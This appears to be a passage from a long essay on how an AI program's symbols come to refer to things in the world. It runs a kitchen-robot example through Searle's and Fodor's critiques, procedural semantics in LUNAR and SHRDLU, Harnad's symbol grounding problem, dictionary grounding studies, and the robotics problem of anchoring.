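The conclusion about the robot needs more support than this. Searle is playing the part of the processor, and a character may have a referent even if the processor doesn't know what it is. A worker in a railway signal box could learn to pull lever 4 when lamp 9 lights up without knowing what either is connected to, and lamp 9 would still indicate a train on a particular stretch of track. Searle would probably answer that the lamp's reference is derived from the engineers who installed it for this purpose. He says something similar about automatic doors and thermostats. He thinks people naturally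 describe tools as knowing and perceiving things because tools are extensions of people's purposes, and that nothing follows from such descriptions. His argument has considerable force against the claim that the robot understands what a mug is. But it doesn't count against derived reference, and it rules out intrinsic reference only if we also assume that even the right kind of causal link could never be enough.

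Searle also argues that an input, an output and a program in between aren't sufficient for understanding. If they were, his stomach would understand things, because at some level of description it processes information, and an onlooker could treat food as its input. He objects similarly to the claim by John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks a theory of mind has failed if it can't distinguish minds from thermostats.

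Designation is open to this complaint as a theory of mind, since a thermostat both responds to the temperature of a room and affects it. It is more defensible as an account of what a robot's symbols connect to, because whether the arm goes to a different place when H1 replaces M7 doesn't depend on how an onlooker describes the robot.

### Renaming every symbol

The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists "wishful mnemonics" as one of three mistakes that the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher would name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then assume that the loop understood something. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's advice to name the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

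The essay *Truly Part of You* describes a test that involves renaming the symbols in a program's data. A program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the token HAPPINESS to the token STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second token G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073. The essay extends the test to all the suggestive English names in a program.

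Soar generates the identifiers in the mug program, so the programmer doesn't need to rename them. She can replace the other words with nonsense, so that (M7 ^type mug) becomes (M7 ^wug blick) and (M7 ^owner Ann) becomes (M7 ^dax fep). If she makes the same replacements in every rule, and in the functions that connect the program to the camera and the arm, both runs go exactly as before.

Someone who had never seen the program couldn't work out what the tokens stand for from the first run, because the same pattern of relations would fit a mug on a tray or a hat on a shelf. In the second run, they could nudge the objects in the kitchen one at a time to see which one changes the coordinates stored with M7, or put M7 into a command and watch what the arm picks up. Both experiments would lead them to Ann's mug, provided the camera software had not confused it with Ben's. If the vision program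 supplies the colour, they could find the token for blue by painting objects.

They couldn't find out in this way what "dax" and "fep" stand for, because no sensor detects that the mug is Ann's. Those tokens are connected to Ann only through the person who typed them in, or through a speech program that produces "fep" when Ben says "Ann". Ben's sentence distinguished the mug from his own only by saying that it was Ann's.

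McDermott meant the renaming exercise as a discipline for programmers, and it works well as one. It doesn't show that symbols have no referents, since renaming every word of English in the same way would leave English speakers talking about the same things. It does remove the meaning that human readers take from the symbols' names, so one then has to examine each symbol to see what else connects it to the world.

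### Symbols that need not designate

Newell and Simon included designation in their definition of a physical symbol system, and hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Paul Rosenbloom, who wrote the 1986 Soar paper with Laird and Newell, proposes a replacement for this hypothesis in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023). He defines a symbol as an indivisible atom distinct from other atoms. Symbols may also combine into structures and designate things, but the definition requires neither. He thinks a system probably needs designation somewhere to be meaningful or to operate at all, though not in every symbol. In his revised hypothesis, the systems that are necessary and sufficient for intelligence are hybrids that attach numbers to symbols, and he counts neural networks among them.

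On this view, "fep" is a symbol whether or not anything connects it to Ann. This is an improvement, because calling something a symbol no longer implies that it has a referent. But the implication easily returns, as it does in Rosenbloom's own example of a small neural network that maps one word to another. He says the pattern of activity on the network's input nodes designates the word "Allen", which in turn designates Allen Newell. A process outside the network converts words into activity, possibly by random assignment, and Rosenbloom says the word plays no part in the network's processing. If somebody assigned the same pattern to "teapot", the network would run as before. The link to Newell seems to come entirely from the people who set up the encoding, and McDermott could fairly have objected to it.

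Rosenbloom also repeats Nils Nilsson's reply to the complaint that symbol systems lack any grounding in the world. Nilsson considered the complaint a misunderstanding, since the original hypothesis already includes grounding. He is right that Newell and Simon's definition mentions objects outside the system, but no definition can connect M7 to a mug.

### What each side would say about the two runs

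In the first run, the program records that the mug is on the tray, but the mug is still on the counter. The program neither moves the mug nor responds to it, so by Newell and Simon's definition M7 designates only an entry in memory. A defender of designation might claim slightly more, because if the installer looked at the mug before typing "blue", the program's data depend on the mug through the installer. Fodor could treat the case like SHRDLU, except that the record can now be wrong about a real mug. Searle would allow M7 only the reference that people give it, and little disagreement remains about this run.

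They disagree about the second run. Vera and Simon would say that M7 designates Ann's mug, because the data come from the mug through the camera and the commands act on it through the arm. Searle would say that the robot's movements come from its wiring and its program, and that any reference comes from the people who built it. Fodor would point out that the computation would have been the same if a simulator had supplied the same coordinates, and he would look for M7's referent, if it has one, in the robot's causal connections to its surroundings.

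Vera and Simon have the better case on whether M7 is connected to a mug, because the nudging experiment gives the same result whoever runs it and whatever they think the symbols mean. Their case for intrinsic reference is weaker, because people designed the camera software to follow mugs, and it may be impossible to say when M7 has been attached to the wrong mug without appealing to what those people, or Ben, wanted.

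They can all agree that the goal test responds only to tokens, but Ben isn't limited in that way. Fodor noted that Jones can't have one procedure for P and another for his own belief that P, but he can have one for P and another for Smith's belief that P. Similarly, Ben can look at the tray and compare what he sees with what the robot has recorded. He may also be mistaken, but his eyes and the robot's camera would have to fail independently. He loses that advantage if he checks the tray on his phone through the robot's camera.

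## Procedural semantics, or meaning as a procedure to run

Vera and Simon equated the semantics of symbols such as CAT with operational definitions. Researchers who built question-answering programs had already applied a similar idea to whole sentences. Their view, called procedural semantics, was that the meaning of an expression is a procedure a system can run. For example, "the mug is on the tray" means the check the robot would run to find out whether the mug is on the tray. This view is attractive to anyone who gives a robot goals, because a procedure can be inspected. Ben could find out what the robot's goal means by reading the program.

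### A question about moon rocks

William Woods developed the approach in a 1967 Harvard thesis and published it in 1968. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) traces it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's notion of truth conditions, the conditions under which a sentence is true. Woods wrote these conditions as procedures that a machine could run to test a statement, answer a question or carry out a command. He wanted a method that would work with any database, whereas earlier programs had usually turned a question into a pattern and matched it against one particular database.

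He first applied it to airline schedules. His program produced procedures for answering questions such as "What flights go from Boston to Washington?", but nobody connected the program to a real database, so the procedures had no data to search.

His next well-known system, LUNAR, did have data. It answered geologists' questions in English about the Apollo 11 moon rocks, using a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries. One of Woods's examples is "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and in LUNAR its "modal" concentration is its concentration in the sample as a whole.

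A parser first arranges the words into a tree of phrases, and rules then translate the tree piece by piece. One rule applies to any clause with a sample as its subject, "have" or "contain" as its verb, and an element, oxide or isotope as its object. It produces the expression (CONTAIN x y), with gaps for the sample and the substance. For "that contain rubidium", LUNAR fills the second gap with RB, the database's code for rubidium. A variable goes in the first gap and stands for each sample in turn. Other rules turn "lunar samples" into a pass through a list called SAMPLES, and "modal plagioclase concentration" into a look-up in the table. The word "average" adds a calculation and "what is" adds a command to print. In simplified form, the result is:

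```
for each X in SAMPLES:
    if (CONTAIN X RB):
        collect the entries (DATALINE X OVERALL PLAG)
print the average of the collected entries
```

CONTAIN and DATALINE are subroutines in the programming language Lisp. When LUNAR runs the procedure, it goes through the list, skips every sample for which CONTAIN returns false, looks up the plagioclase entries for the others and prints one number. Woods points out that CONTAIN has the same name as the English verb only because a programmer chose a name that was easy to remember.

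At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR understood and correctly answered 78 percent of the questions. It failed on another 12 percent because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and on 10 percent because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation. These figures measure how well LUNAR translated the questions, so they would presumably have been the same if a measurement in the table had been wrong.

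### A noun phrase in the blocks world

Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, takes the same approach to SHRDLU. He suggests that all use of language can be thought of as a way of activating procedures in the hearer. SHRDLU kept a list of facts about its scene, for instance that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. It translated the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into five goals, given here in shortened form with an explanation of each:

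```
(IS ?X1 BLOCK)           find a block and call it X1
(COLOR-OF ?X1 RED)       check that X1 is red
(EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1)    check that its sides are equal
(IS ?X2 PYRAMID)         find a pyramid and call it X2
(SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2)        check that X1 supports X2
```

The dictionary entry for "cube" supplies the conditions that X1 is a block and has equal sides. SHRDLU works down the list of goals, searching its database for a fact that matches each one. If the first block it tries is green, the second goal fails, so it goes back and tries another block. If B1 passes every check and B2 is a pyramid, the procedure returns two database labels, B1 for X1 and B2 for X2.

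The same five goals can also test a single object. If X1 stands for B1 at the start, SHRDLU only checks whether B1 fits the description. Newell and Simon had separated the generator of candidates from the test, but here one procedure both generates and tests them. Definitions work this way too. Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU reported that there were no steeples in the scene, and when he told it to build one, it worked out a plan from the definition and did so.

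### Fodor's two objections

Fodor attacked the approach in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). One objection was that translating a sentence doesn't explain what it is about. A compiler turns a programmer's code into machine code, and LUNAR similarly turns English into a program. A dictionary that translates "mug" as "Becher" doesn't help someone who knows neither English nor German. To explain how the English sentence relates to the world, we would also have to explain what the machine code is about.

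Machine code instructions specify operations on the machine's own states, such as fetching the contents of an address, comparing them with something else and storing the result. If a question about a rock is translated into machine code, the translation, read literally, is therefore about those states rather than the rock.

This fits LUNAR well. Woods defines a constant such as S10046, the label of one moon rock, by a procedure that produces a pointer to an object in the computer's model of the world. He treats propositions as true or false "in the data base". On this reading, the procedure is about a table of data, even though the geologist is asking about a rock.

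The geologists' use of LUNAR counts against that reading of their questions. The system let them compare measurements by different researchers, who could disagree about the silicon in S10046 only if they were talking about the same rock. If "the silicon in S10046" meant an entry in the table, two different figures wouldn't conflict, because each would match its own entry.

The natural remedy is to let the procedures use sources outside the table, such as an instrument that analyses the rock or a camera pointed at the tray. Fodor also objected that procedural semantics then becomes a form of verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method for checking whether it is true. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, defended versions of this doctrine in the 1920s and 1930s.

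The standard difficulty for procedural semantics is that a statement can be true or false whether or not anyone can check it. "There was a mug on this counter exactly a hundred years ago" makes sense even if nobody kept a record. There may also be several ways to check the same statement. Ben can find out whether the mug is on the tray by looking, by feeling for it or by weighing the tray. If the method were the meaning, he would be checking a different statement with each method, and anyone who invented a new kind of scale would give the old sentence a new meaning.

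SHRDLU's handling of the word "can" shows that a good test for whether a word applies may not define the word. When Winograd asked whether a pyramid can be supported by a block, SHRDLU answered yes, because it found one that was. When he asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered "I don't know", because there was no such case in the scene and it had no way of examining its own programs for an answer. Looking for an actual case is a sensible way to find out that something is possible, but "can" doesn't mean that there is such a case, since a block could still support a pyramid in a scene that had no pyramids.

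The philosopher Patrick Suppes replies to the problem of several methods in *Procedural Semantics*. He proposes that properties are abstractions of procedures, so two procedures may test for the same property. For example, there may be two ways of deciding whether a flower is a hybrid. Looking and weighing could then both test for being on the tray. Suppes admits that no precise theory explains how to get from procedures to properties. Without one, it is hard to say why looking and weighing belong together, except that both are ways of finding out whether something is on the tray.

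### Compiling a sentence without running it

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had helped develop procedural semantics, replied to Fodor the same year in *What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*. According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Johnson-Laird accused Fodor of inventing strawmen and demolishing them. Dennett, himself a regular target of Fodor's, thinks Johnson-Laird amply defended the charge, and adds that Fodor had never taken much interest in the details of the programs he attacked. The complaint has some merit, but Fodor's point about machine states agrees closely with what Woods wrote about LUNAR's constants.

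In his own theory, Johnson-Laird compared understanding a sentence with compiling a program and then, perhaps, executing it. When Ann tells Ben that the mug is on the tray, he first forms a procedure for checking this. He has understood her whether he then runs the procedure by going to look or takes her word for it.

This distinction answers a crude version of the second objection, on which nobody understands a statement without verifying it, but not the more careful version, on which the meaning is the method whether or not anyone uses it. It also does little to answer the objection about machine code, because a program that nobody runs still consists of symbols, and we still have to explain what they are about.

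Fodor replied in the three-page *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979), and his later work moved further from procedural semantics. According to Dennett, by 1987 Fodor held that a concept denotes a property because the two are causally linked, regardless of the role the concept plays among a person's other concepts. Dennett thinks that content depends on function, and accepts that there may therefore be no final fact about exactly what a given state represents.

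Johnson-Laird's view changed as well. In *Mental models and meaning*, Fowler (2015) examines a later version in which representations get their meaning by corresponding to things in the world. This change suggests that Johnson-Laird no longer relied on procedures alone to explain meaning. Fowler concludes that the later version avoids the older objections but contradicts itself and other parts of Johnson-Laird's theory.

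### Procedures that nobody can carry out

Woods had a better answer to the charge of verificationism. Even in his account of LUNAR, he distinguished what a working program needs from what a theory of meaning needs. LUNAR has to be able to list every sample, but knowing what "sample" means only requires being able to recognise one. LUNAR also has to carry out its commands, but knowing what a command means only requires a procedure for recognising when someone has carried it out. By this standard, a robot without an arm could know what Ben's command means if it had a suitable goal test.

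In *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning*, Woods (1981) later allowed the procedures to be abstract, so that nobody has to be able to run them. This helps with statements about infinite sets. LUNAR can answer "Does every sample contain silicon?" by going through its list, but Woods notes that this method can't prove a claim about infinitely many things. A procedure that tests every even number would never finish, although we can say exactly what it would do at each step. Similarly, the procedure for the mug of a hundred years ago is to look at the counter on that day, which Ben can understand but can't carry out.

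Abstract procedures therefore account for statements that nobody can check, which Johnson-Laird's distinction didn't do. But a procedure that no machine can run has to be specified by what it would detect, and "look whether there is a mug on the counter" uses the words whose meaning it should explain. This brings the account close to Carnap's truth conditions, where Woods began. It still doesn't explain what connects "mug" with mugs, so Fodor's first objection remains.

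In *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, Yorick Wilks, another AI researcher, defends meaning based on procedures by accepting part of that objection. He argues that meaning is best thought of as other words. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he holds that people compare their representations only as a whole with the world. He also applies the complaint about translation to Fodor's own claim, made with Ernest Lepore, that the meaning of "dog" is DOG. Wilks replies that they might as well have written G00971 if the word in capitals is an arbitrary name for whatever "dog" denotes.

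Wilks is right that writing a word in capitals explains nothing. His own view may suit dictionaries, which explain words with other words. It doesn't help Ben much, because he needs to know whether one entry, M7, is attached to the right mug, and the robot's memory might match the kitchen very well as a whole even if it isn't.

### What an expression denotes and what happens when it runs

LUNAR's notation gets its meaning from Lisp subroutines. Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat (1995), in *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics*, observe that published accounts of the approach depended heavily on Lisp and never defined the notation with complete precision, which they set out to do. The dependence matters because Lisp itself combines two different relations between an expression and its meaning. Brian Cantwell Smith worked this out in the early 1980s, and two lines are enough to show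 it:

```
(+ 2 3)       returns 5
(quote M7)    returns M7
```

The first expression denotes the number five. Running it returns the numeral "5", which is another name for that number. The second expression is a quotation, so it denotes the symbol M7, and running it returns that symbol. Programmers call both operations evaluation, although Lisp returns a name for the thing denoted by the first expression and the thing itself for the second. Smith's remedy was to describe separately what an expression denotes and what happens when the machine runs it.

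Smith's later book *Computational Reflections* applies the distinction to computers in general. Numbers are abstract, so no mechanism can touch them, and computers process numerals instead. A robot's program can't return a kitchen counter either. If a rule looks up where M7 is, it gets the symbol K1, even though Ben wants to know about the counter. Smith also objects that Newell and Simon's account of meaning treats symbols as referring to states inside the machine.

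Fodor's literal reading of machine code now looks less compelling. Running LUNAR's procedure involves only the table, but that doesn't mean the procedure denotes the table. It may be about rocks, just as (+ 2 3) is about a number. But a supporter of procedural semantics can't adopt this answer without giving up the claim that the procedure is the meaning.

Smith doesn't think any mechanism could supply the missing part. He says reference isn't an "effective" relation, because it doesn't work by one thing acting on another. A program that simulates traffic in Bangalore would still be about Bangalore if someone ran it inside a lead vault. Likewise, M7 could still refer to Ann's mug after someone covered the camera, although no procedure could then reach the mug. One can accept this and still think the camera originally helped to give M7 its referent. A photograph of Ann remains a photograph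 of her after she leaves the room, but only because light from her once reached the film.

### Goals whose meaning is a check

Identifying meaning with a procedure has an awkward consequence for goals. Suppose the programmer defines "on" by the manual's simplified rule for blocks. A mug held in the gripper over the tray also satisfies that rule. If "the mug is on the tray" means that this check passes, then the robot has achieved its goal while still holding the mug.

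The programmer notices and adds the condition that the gripper must be empty. She would call this fixing a bug. On the strict procedural view, the old check tested the old goal correctly, and she has replaced that goal with a new one. Calling the change a bug fix makes sense only if "on the tray" already meant something that the check failed to detect.

The same is true of LUNAR. If a clerk had entered olivine for a rock that contains none, CONTAIN would have returned true, and on the strict view the answer "yes" would have been correct, but geologists would have corrected the table. SHRDLU didn't raise this problem, because its blocks existed only as data.

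A defender of procedural semantics can try to account for error by adding a second procedure. Perhaps the goal means the check Ben would make, which is to look at the tray and maybe nudge the mug. The robot's check is then wrong whenever its result differs from his. This is close to how people judge robots, but it takes the meaning of the goal from Ben instead of from the program. Ben's check also has the same problem, because he can misjudge the position of a mug in poor light, and he would call that a mistake too.

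The defender could instead appeal to one of Woods's abstract procedures, one that would always recognise when the mug is on the tray. Any check the robot or Ben actually makes could then be wrong. But this procedure isn't in the robot's program, so Ben could no longer find out what the goal means by reading the code.

An engineer can still define "on" by a procedure, as Soar programmers do, but she should treat the definition as possibly wrong. She can run the procedure on mugs that stand on trays, hang above them or lean against the rim, and see where it gives the wrong result. To recognize a wrong result, she has to decide which mugs are on the trays without using the procedure.

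## Grounding symbols for kinds of things in perception

To check whether a mug is on a tray, a program first needs a way to detect mugs. In the Soar program, separate vision software detects the mug and sends the word "mug" to working memory, where the rules treat it like any other string of letters. In 1990, Harnad asked how such symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself instead of coming from the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. It mainly concerns words for kinds of things, such as "mug" or "horse".

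### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is like someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar words, and the learner would never find out what any of them meant. He thinks an adult who already speaks another language might just manage it by relying on that language and on knowledge of the world, much as people do when they decipher ancient scripts, but a first-language learner would have nothing to rely on.

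The usual reply, which Harnad attributes to Fodor among others, was that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad agrees that symbols need a connection, but he thinks making it is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition. One can't finish the symbolic program first and then plug in a camera, because most of the difficulty lies in picking out the objects the symbols refer to.

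### From images to the zebra

Harnad's proposal begins with two human abilities. People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, which he calls discrimination, and they can recognise both as horses and not donkeys, which he calls identification.

He proposes iconic representations for discrimination. These are analog copies of the patterns that objects produce on the sense organs, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. The system compares two icons by laying one over the other and measuring the mismatch. But it can't identify horses from icons alone, because there are endlessly many icons, and the images of horses shade gradually into those of donkeys and mules.

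Identification therefore needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things one might confuse with them. Some feature detectors may be innate, but most have to be learned. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them by naming icons and adjusting the weight of each feature whenever feedback shows that a name was wrong. A robot trained this way might come to rely on handles and height to tell mugs from bowls, and to ignore colour. What it learns is provisional, because a robot that has never seen a jug may call the first one a mug and need further training.

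At this stage the robot has labels for things, but Harnad doesn't yet count them as meaningful symbols. A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears hasn't stated that anything is a horse. For that, it must be able to combine its labels by rules into descriptions. Suppose that "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded. The system can then define a new word without any new training:

```
zebra = horse & stripes
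```

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes". "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". The description would also fit a horse in a striped blanket, so a real definition would need more detail, but it would work in the same way.

Angelo Cangelosi, Harnad and others later simulated this inheritance with a small neural network, which Taddeo and Floridi describe in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. The network had 49 input units that served as a retina and six for words. It first learned to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. Finally, it learned to combine those names with new words, as in "square is symmetric", so that "symmetric" became connected to pictures through "square".

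Harnad would test a complete system by its behaviour as well as its formal structure. If the system can discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, he considers the symbols' meaning intrinsic to it.

### A five-word dictionary

*A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (Liu, 2025) formalizes the dictionary problem. A symbolic language consists of a set of symbols S, a function D that gives the symbols in each symbol's definition, and a grounding set G, whose members have no definitions and get their meaning from outside. The definitional closure of a symbol s, written C(s), contains s, the symbols that define it, the symbols that define those, and so on. A symbol is groundable if its closure contains at least one member of G.

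Here is a dictionary with only five words, reduced to the main words of each definition:

```
mug      vessel, handle
cup      vessel
vessel   cup
handle   grip
grip     handle
```

The closure of "mug" contains all five words. "Cup" and "vessel" share a closure that contains only those two words, and "handle" and "grip" likewise share a closure that contains only them. If G is empty, no closure can contain a member of G, so no word is groundable. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for a dictionary of any size.

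Liu's theorem is stronger than this. It holds that no purely symbolic system that can express arithmetic can completely and consistently determine which of its own sentences are groundable. Five words can't express arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The proof uses a technique from Gödel to construct a sentence P that says, in effect, "P is not groundable." If P were groundable, the system would prove that P is false, which Liu treats as a contradiction. If P isn't groundable, the system proves P, which is meaningless by the system's own definitions.

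This adds very little. When G is empty, the system can always correctly answer that a sentence isn't groundable. P is then both ungroundable and provable, but so is 1 + 1 = 2, since nothing in the system is groundable. Anyone who finds P paradoxical should find all of the system's arithmetic paradoxical too. According to the paper's appendix, a fixed procedure can compute which sentences are groundable, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem.

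Liu also argues that any finite grounding set leaves some provable sentence ungrounded, and that grounding therefore can't be algorithmic. This argument uses another sentence that denies its own groundability. Liu says it can't be groundable because the system would then refute it. But a groundable sentence can be false, as "Mugs never have handles" is. In *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Liu (2025) restates the limits by defining grounding as data compression, and points out that no program can compress most strings of data. But that is because most strings are random, and data recorded in a kitchen isn't. A robot might also compress its camera recordings very well without having a symbol for mugs.

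The definition of "groundable" has its own flaw, as the small dictionary shows. Suppose a learner knows only what handles are. "Handle" goes into G and loses its definition, and "mug" is now groundable because its closure contains "handle". But the learner couldn't tell a mug from a frying pan. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) had already used a stricter definition, on which a learner can reach a word only after grounding or reaching every word in its definition. From "handle", the learner can reach only "grip". From "cup" and "handle", the learner reaches "vessel" and "grip", and then "mug", so two grounded words are enough for the whole dictionary.

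### How many words a real dictionary needs

On this stricter definition, we can ask how few words a person must learn from experience to learn all the others by looking them up. Blondin Massé and colleagues draw an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They prove that a set of words grounds the dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. The five-word dictionary has two circles, cup–vessel and handle–grip, so the minimum is two words, which can be chosen in four ways. In their own example, which has 15 words, the minimum is five. The calculation is hard for large dictionaries because no known method finds the smallest set in every graph within a reasonable time.

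Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, attempted it for four English dictionaries. They first removed every word that no definition used, then the words this left unused, and so on until they could remove no more. They call the remaining words the Kernel. In the small dictionary, the Kernel would be every word except "mug". They then used optimisation software to look for the fewest words that would break every circle.

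| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

In each case the smallest set is less than 2 percent of the words, though the figures for the two larger dictionaries are close approximations. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) had put the smallest set at about half the Kernel, while the later study puts it at about 15 percent of the Kernel. The Cambridge and Longman learners' dictionaries are supposed to define everything with 2,000 common words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the dictionaries don't keep to this rule, but that far fewer than 2,000 words would be enough to define everything in them.

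Only some of the grounding words name things people can see and touch. Most of the Kernel is a core of words that define one another. On average, people learn these words early and use them often, but they are no more concrete than the rest of the dictionary. Smaller groups of more concrete words surround the core. Every smallest grounding set includes words from both, so a camera and a gripper might not be enough to ground one.

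The counts are probably too low for a real learner. The study ignored word order and small words such as "if" and "off", so "a vessel with a handle" and "a vessel without a handle" would count as the same definition. It also kept only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) explains that this spared the researchers from determining which meaning of a word each definition used. Still, the basic result is plausible. A robot that could follow definitions wouldn't need separate training for every word it uses.

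### Meaning supplied from outside

The dictionary studies assume that perception can ground some words. In their 2005 review, Taddeo and Floridi argue that nobody had explained how a machine could ground words this way by itself. They require a solution to meet the "zero semantical commitment condition". Under this condition, an artificial agent may start with sensors, motors and learning algorithms, but it may not start with meanings, and nobody may supply them later. They conclude that all eight proposals they examine break this condition.

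Harnad's network breaks it because a teacher chooses the training pictures and says which names are correct. A network can also look for patterns without a teacher, but Taddeo and Floridi reply that its designers still build in biases and check whether the groups it finds make sense. They object similarly to Ron Sun's program CLARION, which learns by trial and error to achieve its goals, because a programmer sets the goals and rewards. Sun suggested that machines might evolve the necessary abilities, but Taddeo and Floridi answer that the programmer would then choose the formula that determines which machines survive.

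It's doubtful that anything could meet this condition. Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can, including the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed, and other critics have also said that their solution fails it. Children wouldn't meet it either, because they are born with perceptual biases and adults correct them when they call a cow a horse. If a child's word "horse" still refers to horses, then a teacher's help doesn't prevent a word from referring. The robot will also keep sorting mugs from bowls without the teacher once its training is over.

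Taddeo and Floridi do have a point about mistakes, however. Suppose the robot calls a sugar bowl a mug because its feature detectors respond to the handle just as they do to a mug's. This counts as a mistake because Ben, who trained the robot, doesn't use the word "mug" for sugar bowls. Vera and Simon had the same trouble explaining why CAT was wrong when a fox triggered it. Harnad's feedback supplies the missing standard for correct use, but that standard comes from Ben.

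van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, agrees that a causal connection through sensors isn't enough for one thing to be about another. In his theory, living organisms have a standard of their own. Each contains an implicit estimate of how well it is reproducing, and the lower the estimate, the more the organism varies its structure and behaviour. The estimate can be wrong, and so can the symbols that contribute to it, such as one for danger. van Hateren doubts that people would accept this solution in machines, since it depends on their reproducing themselves.

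### Robots that invent their own words

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, accepts much of the demand for independence. He admits that Shakey didn't meet it, because its meanings were hand-coded. He also doesn't think training a robot on examples solves the problem, because people still choose the examples and supply the words. He thinks a robot has to establish the links between words and things itself, and he claims his robots did.

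Steels's robots began as cameras on movable mounts, and later versions were dog-like and then humanoid. In one experiment, two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. One robot chooses a sample, finds a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, and says its name for that category. The other robot looks up the category it associates with the name and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if the first robot agrees that this is the sample it chose. The robots can form new categories when a game requires them, so nobody has to give them a list of colours. Steels takes their increasing success as they play as evidence that they have grounded their words.

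The experiment is a good answer to Harnad's worry that a program's symbols mean something only to its readers. A visitor who didn't know the robots' words would have to watch the games to find out which colours they stood for, and could get them wrong. But people designed the game and decided what would count as success, so Taddeo and Floridi could object to it as they did to CLARION. How serious that objection is depends on whether a system needs goals of its own before its symbols can mean anything to it. Müller suggests that the whole problem needs rethinking with the role of goals in mind.

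A robot that met the zero commitment condition could be worse for Ben than one that didn't. It might put mugs and vases in one category, as tall things with an opening at the top, and he would have to learn its vocabulary before he could ask for anything. He needs the robot's word "mug" to cover the same objects as his own. The obvious solution is for people to supply examples and correct the robot's mistakes, but Taddeo and Floridi rule this out. Their condition is therefore a poor requirement for a machine that takes instructions, though it may suit a theory of intrinsic meaning.

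### Links between symbols inside the machine

The philosopher William Rapaport questions whether grounding takes a system beyond its own symbols. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, cites his attempt to show that syntax is sufficient for semantics. The word "mug" and the icons and feature detectors that Harnad connects it to are all inside the robot. On Rapaport's view, grounding therefore links some internal symbols to others, which is still syntax. He thinks this is enough for meaning and that people are in the same situation, since a brain can only connect the word "horse" with its own perceptions of horses.

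This is right about what the program can do and fits Fodor's formality condition, but it leaves out where the icons come from. A robot that received an old camera recording instead of live images could connect "mug" with the same features, but it would fail Harnad's behavioural test as soon as somebody moved something. Rapaport could reply that this affects what the robot knows, not what its words mean, but Ben still couldn't give such a robot useful commands.

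### Sorting mugs from bowls

Suppose that, after training, the robot applies "mug" to almost the same objects as Ben does, even in kitchens it has never seen. It can now make the entry (M7 ^type mug) itself, without an installer looking at the object and typing in a word, and can correct the entry after a closer look. If Ben tells it that a tankard is a large mug with a lid, it may recognise the first one it sees.

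This doesn't yet let the robot identify Ann's mug. A category is useful for sorting because it ignores the differences between mugs. Icons preserve those differences, so the robot could use them to tell Ann's mug from Ben's if hers had a chip in the rim. But the two mugs look alike, and no sensor can detect who owns which. Without other information, the robot is as likely to pick up Ben's mug as Ann's.

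## Keeping a symbol attached to one particular object

To fetch Ann's mug and leave Ben's, the robot has to connect M7 with one mug and keep that connection while both mugs move, disappear from view and reappear. Roboticists call this anchoring. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (2000), Coradeschi and Saffiotti pointed out that every robot with a symbolic program must do this somehow, yet nobody had studied it systematically as a separate problem. Their examples were an unmanned aircraft watching traffic and a robot finding its way around an office. In a fuller account in 2003, they defined anchoring as creating and maintaining a link between symbols and sensor data "that refer to the same physical object".

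### Finding, tracking and reacquiring the mug

The 2003 account starts with two separate parts of a robot. The symbolic part has names for individual things, such as M7, and predicates, such as "blue" and "mug". The perceptual part produces percepts, which are sets of measurements that the software assumes come from one object. For example, a percept might contain a hue of 221 degrees, a height of 9.5 centimetres and a position on the counter.

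A relation called g connects the two parts by listing which measured values fit which predicate. For the kitchen, it might include:

```
g(blue, hue, v)       holds if v is between 200 and 250 degrees
g(small, height, v)   holds if v is less than 12 centimetres
```

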